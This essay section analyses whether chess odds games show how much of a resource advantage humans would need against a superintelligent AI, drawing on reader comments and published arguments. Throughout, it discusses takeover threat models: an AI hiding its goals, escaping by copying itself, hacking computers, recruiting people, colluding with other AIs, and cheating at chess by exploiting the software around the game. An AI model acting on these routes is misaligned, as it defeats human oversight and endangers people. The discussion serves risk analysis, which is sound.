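Other people think chess has almost no bearing on the question. One LessWrong reader wrote that titotal's experiment gives essentially no information about anything important, because the handicap an amateur needs to beat Stockfish doesn't show what handicap humanity would need to beat an AI. Another reader replied that the experiment took little effort and could have produced a surprise. If Stockfish had kept winning with hardly any pieces, that reader would have raised their estimate of what intelligence can do. This is a good reason to run the experiment, but the result still doesn't measure anything outside chess. titotal agrees that humans would need an advantage far larger than having 30% more people, since outnumbered generals have often won.

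### A dispute about the size of the handicap

In an exchange on LessWrong, Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI systems, wrote that he was pessimistic about finding reliable safeguards against a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. He thought it exceptionally hard to work out how something so much smarter might evade them. A reader replied that people can beat Stockfish at queen odds, and suggested thinking of each safeguard as an extra piece on the human side.

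The reply was that Stockfish had trained for normal chess and plays badly without a queen, whereas a superintelligence would have learned about a world that already contains the safeguards. The reader was not convinced, and guessed that people would reliably beat an engine at queen odds even if someone spent trillions of dollars training it to play that way. Another commenter mentioned the Leela queen-odds bot and asked whether the reader could beat it. The reader admitted that they might not, but said that top players could, and offered to bet on themselves against a god that started without a queen and a knight.

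The other commenter replied that everyone agrees a person can beat a god if the game is unbalanced enough, but did not find this very useful because it is hard to judge how unbalanced the game has to be. The commenter offered to bet $20 that the reader couldn't win more than six games out of ten against Leela at the new odds.

Within a few messages, the reader raised their estimate of a safe handicap by a knight. They had to revise it once a better odds giver appeared, but they could still claim that some handicap is decisive, because no result could refute that. Anyone who compares safeguards to chess pieces faces the same difficulty, because nobody knows how many pieces a given safeguard is worth. The reader also made a point that the chess results don't address. An AI that escaped and ran on millions of hacked computers would have changed the material balance during the conflict, so people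 should concentrate on keeping their advantage.

### The number of possible actions

Anyone who knows tic-tac-toe can draw against any opponent, because the game has so few positions that extra intelligence soon stops helping. Chess has far more positions, and skill matters more, although the best engines mostly draw with each other. Some of titotal's readers extend this pattern to the real world, where they expect a small advantage in intelligence to be decisive because so many actions are possible. One compares people managing their affairs to a four-year-old playing a third game of chess who keeps forgetting the rules.

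The underlying argument is that the handicap needed to make a game even shrinks as both players approach perfect play. Between two perfect players, any decisive handicap settles the result. Grandmasters are far enough from perfect to lose at knight odds in blitz. If people are even further from the best possible play in politics, war and engineering, they would need a larger advantage there. The evidence on forecasting and persuasion suggests that how far people are from the best possible performance varies a lot between tasks, so there may be no single figure for "the real world".

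Having many possible actions also doesn't guarantee having many useful ones. Another reader points out that practical plans need a margin for error, because nobody controls events exactly. In chess, even a player with one piece left can put it on exactly the square they intend. Outside chess, precise action takes equipment, money and people, so a mind with few resources can carry out fewer of the plans it thinks of.

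*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* argues that people understand the physics of energy production so well that they have probably at least considered any energy technology a superintelligence might build, even if their own attempts failed. This seems plausible for power stations but less convincing for fields such as biology, where people understand much less.

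The number of possible actions therefore favours the AI, though by an unknown amount. The size of the advantage depends on how many winning plans need few resources, which we can't learn by counting possible actions.

### Moves outside the rules

Stockfish can't edit the file that records the position, or assault and rob its opponent. A more general AI might look for such options if it were losing. According to a Palisade study discussed in Cognitive Revolution's *Reward Hacking by Reasoning Models & Loss of Control Scenarios*, reasoning models can already cheat at chess by exploiting the software around the game.

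The more important way an AI could go beyond the rules of a game is by inventing new technology. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued that an AI as far above people as people are above ants could develop technologies that are hard to imagine now, which in principle would probably give it a decisive advantage over everyone else in the world. The host compared this to a group with guns fighting a group with swords. In a chess odds game, it would be like letting the player without a queen make new pieces that the opponent had never seen.

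Bourgon's argument depends on how the AI would build the weapon it has thought of. A design for a gun is no use to someone without metal, tools and time. The more people and machinery the AI needs to build the weapon, the more chances its opponents have to notice.

A chess engine's opponent has to play the game, whereas the operators of a data centre running an AI can cut the power. People can also change the rules of their own institutions. One LessWrong reader thought that an AI could easily topple these institutions, and gave the example of Operation Bernhard, in which Nazi Germany forged British banknotes. The reader argued that forgery on a larger scale might have wrecked the British economy. Another reader replied that Britain could have issued a more secure note and used tax and bank records to restore people's wealth to an earlier level.

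An institution such as money is easier to repair than a lost chess position, but only if people notice the damage and still have a government able to respond. The lack of fixed rules in a real conflict helps whichever side can think of more ways to use that freedom, which would normally be the more intelligent one. However, while people control the machines, they can switch them off, an option that no chess player has against an opponent.

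### Who chooses when the conflict starts

A player in an odds match has to start with a piece missing, but an AI with few resources doesn't have to start a fight. One reader argues that the best strategy for a clever but weak side is to cooperate, make allies, hide and gather resources in secret. In many imagined wars, a supposedly smarter AI attacks while it is weak, a mistake an ordinary person would avoid. A commenter on titotal's blog adds that detecting deceit is a contest of intelligence, so people can't assume they will find the AI at its weakest moment.

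The first reader argues that the comparison of resources matters only if people discover the problem during an interval that the reader expects to be narrow. If the developers detect it before they let the AI act, they can choose not to run it. If people discover it only when an army is needed to stop the AI, the AI has probably had time to hide copies of itself and win over powerful people.

Another reader thinks AI systems are already in the interval. They can draw on a great deal of human knowledge and interact with society, but they can't access the files that contain their own parameters, and most of the developers' employees couldn't smuggle those files out either. On this view, an AI's first attempt to escape would be a fairly even contest, but if it succeeded, people would find it much harder to recover.

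Waiting is also risky for the AI. It has to judge correctly when it is strong enough, and a less capable AI could get this wrong or fail to hide its intentions. It can profess its love for mankind indefinitely, as one reader puts it, but to gain power it has to acquire money, machines or influence at some point, and people may notice. While it waits, its developers could also replace it with a newer system that has different goals.

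On the other hand, people may remove the AI's handicap themselves. One reader worried that companies would find it easier to increase an AI's resources than its intelligence, and asked how Stockfish would do with three extra queens. A company that trusts its AI has commercial reasons to let it manage money, staff and equipment. By the time a conflict began, the AI could be the side with the material advantage.

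The strongest objection on this list to titotal's comparison is that an opponent could choose when to fight. A competent one would try to avoid a conflict while people still had a large resource advantage, though this doesn't show that such an advantage would fail.

### Speed without turns

Odds games usually give the human extra time, and even a very fast engine has to wait for its opponent to move, but in a real conflict neither side has to wait. One of titotal's readers imagines an AI making a thousand moves for each human one. One estimate, in a comment published by Understanding AI, is that language models work hundreds of times faster than people and never tire. Even an AI whose abilities stopped improving around human level would then look like a genius, because it could put so much work into any problem.

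titotal writes that it is hard to outthink a missile heading for a server farm at 800 km/h. If the missile starts 400 km away, it arrives in half an hour. An AI that thinks a hundred times faster than a person would have the equivalent of 50 hours to consider its response. That is plenty of time to find a good move if one exists, such as sending a copy of itself elsewhere or interfering with the missile's guidance. If it had prepared neither a copy nor access to the guidance system, the extra hours might be worthless.

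Speed therefore strongly favours the AI in anything it can do through a computer. In the persuasion experiments, when the researchers slowed the AI to human speed, its lead over coached debaters disappeared. Speed helps much less with factories, experiments and transport, because planning them faster does not make the physical processes faster.

### One agent against many people

Unlike chess pieces, which a single player controls, governments and armies may not act together. titotal's scenario, in which the world's militaries combine against an AI, assumes that people would agree the AI was dangerous. One reader asked what had stopped anyone from firing a missile at the servers running GPT-4. OpenAI and most of its customers considered the model safe and useful. Another reader expected that, even with solid evidence of a rogue AI, many countries would find reasons not to act and others would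 get stuck in disagreements.

In ordinary chess, capturing a knight weakens the other side's position but does not affect how well it thinks. A third reader imagined a version of Stockfish that runs at full speed only while its king, queen, bishops and knights are inside a four-by-four block of squares, and gets less computing power as they move away. Its opponent could then make it stupider by scattering its pieces. Human societies are a bit like this, because their ability to think together depends on governments, markets and communications that an opponent can attack.

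People can be divided, unlike the pieces in odds chess, and this favours the AI. How much it helps depends on whether people see the AI as a common enemy. An AI that openly attacked everyone could unite them against it, as Diplomacy players unite against someone who looks too strong. It would do better to seem the smaller threat, as Cortés did.

The AI might not be a single agent either. The comment in Understanding AI describes millions of copies dividing the work and pursuing one goal around the clock. If the copies shared a goal, they would avoid many of the quarrels that weaken human alliances. But copies that receive different information or instructions might disagree, and chess engines provide no evidence about whether they would.

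### Dependence on people for power and hardware

A chess engine that starts without its queen still has a working computer, but an AI in conflict with people could lose the computers it runs on. Its position is therefore weaker than any odds game suggests, because its opponents could reduce its intelligence as well as its resources.

One of titotal's readers objects that people may own resources without being able to use them. People have nuclear weapons, but they might have no target if an AI had copies in many places. They also own most of the world's computers, but an AI could take over some of them by hacking. The Understanding AI commenter expects that an AI with access to money could pay or persuade people to do physical work for it, so it wouldn't need robots at first.

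An AI could reduce its dependence on people by hacking computers or hiring workers, but neither would remove it quickly. Few personal computers have the memory to run the largest AI models, so hacked machines are a poor substitute for a data centre. Hired workers can tell others about the work, change their minds or ask what it is for. And as long as only people can maintain the power stations and chip factories, an AI that killed those people would soon lose its power supply. This is titotal's best point, but it would be much weaker if robots did that work.

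### Knowledge of the opponent

Leela uses the same model of human mistakes against everyone. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that Leela could improve by using a particular player's past games. The author expects a moderate gain from improvements of this kind and from longer searches.

An AI that learned from a large part of everything people have written would start with a much broader model of people. A commenter on titotal's blog counts this knowledge as a resource, so the AI might begin with less of a disadvantage than the comparison of armies suggests. But another reader notes that no amount of calculation reveals a hidden submarine's position if the available information doesn't determine it.

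Some readers hoped people could win by being unpredictable. One described beating well-trained martial artists, including a two-time national karate champion, by doing things no trained fighter would do, but admitted that such a trick usually works only once because the expert adapts. Another reader pointed out that people are bad at acting randomly, and that simple programs can beat them at rock-paper-scissors by predicting their choices.

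The skills that matter in a conflict with AI may be unlike those used in chess. A reader commenting on *The bullseye framework*, another essay by titotal, lists abilities that developers might want an AI to have, such as strategic planning, cybersecurity, influencing people and running large organisations. The reader argues that these overlap heavily with the abilities needed to take control. If so, an AI would be better prepared for the conflict than Stockfish was for queen odds.

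titotal benefited from that lack of preparation. One reader had given him a 1% chance at queen odds, expecting him to play his normal game, and felt cheated when he described a strategy designed for an extra queen. He could change his approach when the problem changed, and Stockfish couldn't. An equally adaptable AI would not give its opponents this advantage.

People have an advantage in studying their opponent. They can run the same AI thousands of times in tests to look for weaknesses, as researchers did with the fixed copy of KataGo that lost to the ring attack. An AI can't practise against copies of a government, only against a simulation, which may be wrong in important ways. People keep this advantage only while they have access to the version they are worried about and that version behaves in tests as it would elsewhere.

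### Planning far ahead

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, argue that intelligence matters less as plans get longer. They expect AI to surpass people at tasks that someone can check when they are finished, such as writing software or designing a bridge. A plan to take over the world would take years and involve a huge number of people who react to each other. Small errors in predicting such a system grow, as they do in weather forecasts, until the best analyst does no better than someone with a rule of thumb. Chess is a poor guide to such plans because its rules let a player work out long sequences of moves exactly.

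Barak and Edelman use cognitive test scores from the Swedish army to argue that quick processing of information is not the key to leadership. If it were, they would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average. Men who later became chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average. Doctors had scored 1.2 above average, but the executives earned about three times as much as the doctors.

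The scores only weakly support such a large conclusion. Executives also need connections, ambition and a willingness to take the job, and companies can't always hire whoever scores highest. In the same data, the average score rises from 0.4 standard deviations above the mean for chief executives of the smallest companies to 0.85 for those of the largest, so intelligence seems to help at least a little. Differences among Swedish men are also weak evidence about a system whose intelligence exceeds all of theirs by more than they differ from each other.

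Barak and Edelman also argue that a company run entirely by AI would have little advantage over one with a human chief executive and AI engineers, because most of the benefit comes from the engineers. In a conflict with an AI, people would likewise have narrower AI systems to find security holes, check software and watch other AIs. An odds game in which the human may consult an engine would resemble such a conflict much more closely than any match on record, and the human would win it at queen odds.

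Barak and Edelman also mention a warning from chess history in a footnote. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a human and an engine consistently beat engines playing alone. Major tournaments for such teams seem to have stopped after AlphaZero, presumably because the human no longer helped. If the same happened in strategy, people would have to choose between following AI advice they couldn't check and making worse decisions on their own.

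*AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* reaches almost the opposite conclusion about long contests. It argues that an AI wouldn't need brilliant plans, only slightly more consistent decisions than any group of people opposing it, because small advantages accumulate. Its example is the team game Dota 2, where it supposes that each extra 1,500 rating points triples a player's odds of winning. A player with the maximum rating of about 14,000 would then have odds of 6,561 to 1 against an average player rated about 2,000, because the gap triples the odds eight times.

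That skill gap is very large, equivalent to about 1,530 Elo points, so it doesn't illustrate a slight edge. Both teams also start with the same resources. A slight edge can overcome a large handicap only if the contest lasts long enough, as in the poker example with unequal stacks.

The two essays disagree mainly about whether an AI's edge persists. If each decision gives quick feedback, as in trading or hacking, an AI can keep making slightly better choices and collect the gains. If the result depends on events years away that nobody can predict, the edge may disappear, and making more decisions of that kind won't help. An AI could avoid part of the problem by planning a few steps at a time and adjusting as it goes, as successful people usually do.

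The essay also defines intelligence as the ability to choose what happens despite opposition. An AI more intelligent than all people together would then win by definition. But judging whether an AI is more intelligent would require taking its resources into account, and odds games are meant to keep resources separate from intelligence.

### One attempt or many

The Leela bots can keep playing after any number of losses, but an AI that tried to take power and failed might never get another chance. Barak and Edelman point out that this also affects how it could learn. A chess program can try a move and then go back to the same position, but nobody can reset the world. If each step of a plan has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, a ten-step plan succeeds 60% of the time and a hundred-step plan only 0.6% of the time. A program learning by trial and error would hardly ever complete a long plan.

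An AI can prepare for a conflict by practising in simulations, learning general skills from shorter tasks, or reading about what people have tried. But Leela has played hundreds of thousands of practice games at the handicap it gives its opponents, and no AI could have comparable experience of overthrowing real governments.

One of titotal's readers says that people could catch thousands of AIs below the dangerous threshold and still lose to the first one above it. If 100 AIs each made one attempt with an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 63%. In practice the chances would not be independent, because each failure would show people what to look for, but this would help only if people responded to the warnings and the next AI wasn't much more capable than the last.

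Any single AI is in a worse position than Leela because it must succeed at its first attempt, but if there is a long series of AIs, people would have to defeat every one of them.

### How the authors of takeover scenarios treat the handicap

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), agree with Miles. They argue that people can be confident a superintelligence would win without knowing how, just as they can predict that Stockfish will beat them without predicting its moves. Yudkowsky's story *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* begins with a visiting International Master who offers a chess game to anyone in a small town. The game is played without odds, so like Miles's example it illustrates a difference in skill but not in resources.

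Elsewhere in their argument, Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI without hands to get money and human helpers through the internet, then develop technology that makes the original imbalance irrelevant. They therefore don't need to claim that intelligence can beat an army directly. Their case depends on the AI first gaining these resources and technology, which has no counterpart in odds chess because Leela can't regain missing pieces by helping its opponent.

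The AI 2027 scenario, which Kokotajlo and several colleagues published in 2025, describes such steps in detail. In one of its two endings, the leading AI hides its goals and wins the trust of the government and the public. People let it build a large robot economy, and it kills them with biological weapons only when it no longer needs their help. The AI never fights at a material disadvantage, because people give it resources in the belief that it is on their side, and it waits to attack until it has more than they do.

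Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected that the scenario lets the leading AI's powers grow enormously while everyone else's defences stay about the same. He argued that if AI can cover the countryside with factories by 2030, other AIs could have fitted buildings with air filters and infection sensors by then. People could also use their own AI to guard against hacking and manipulation. He accepted that the leading AI would be the most intelligent, but expected defenders with slightly weaker AI and far more resources to be much harder to kill than the scenario assumes.

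This is close to titotal's suggestion that people could use a less intelligent AI against a rogue one. That suggestion depends on the defending systems staying loyal, and AI 2027 assumes that they don't. In that ending, the leading American and Chinese AIs make a deal, so the resources people were counting on for defence end up on the other side.
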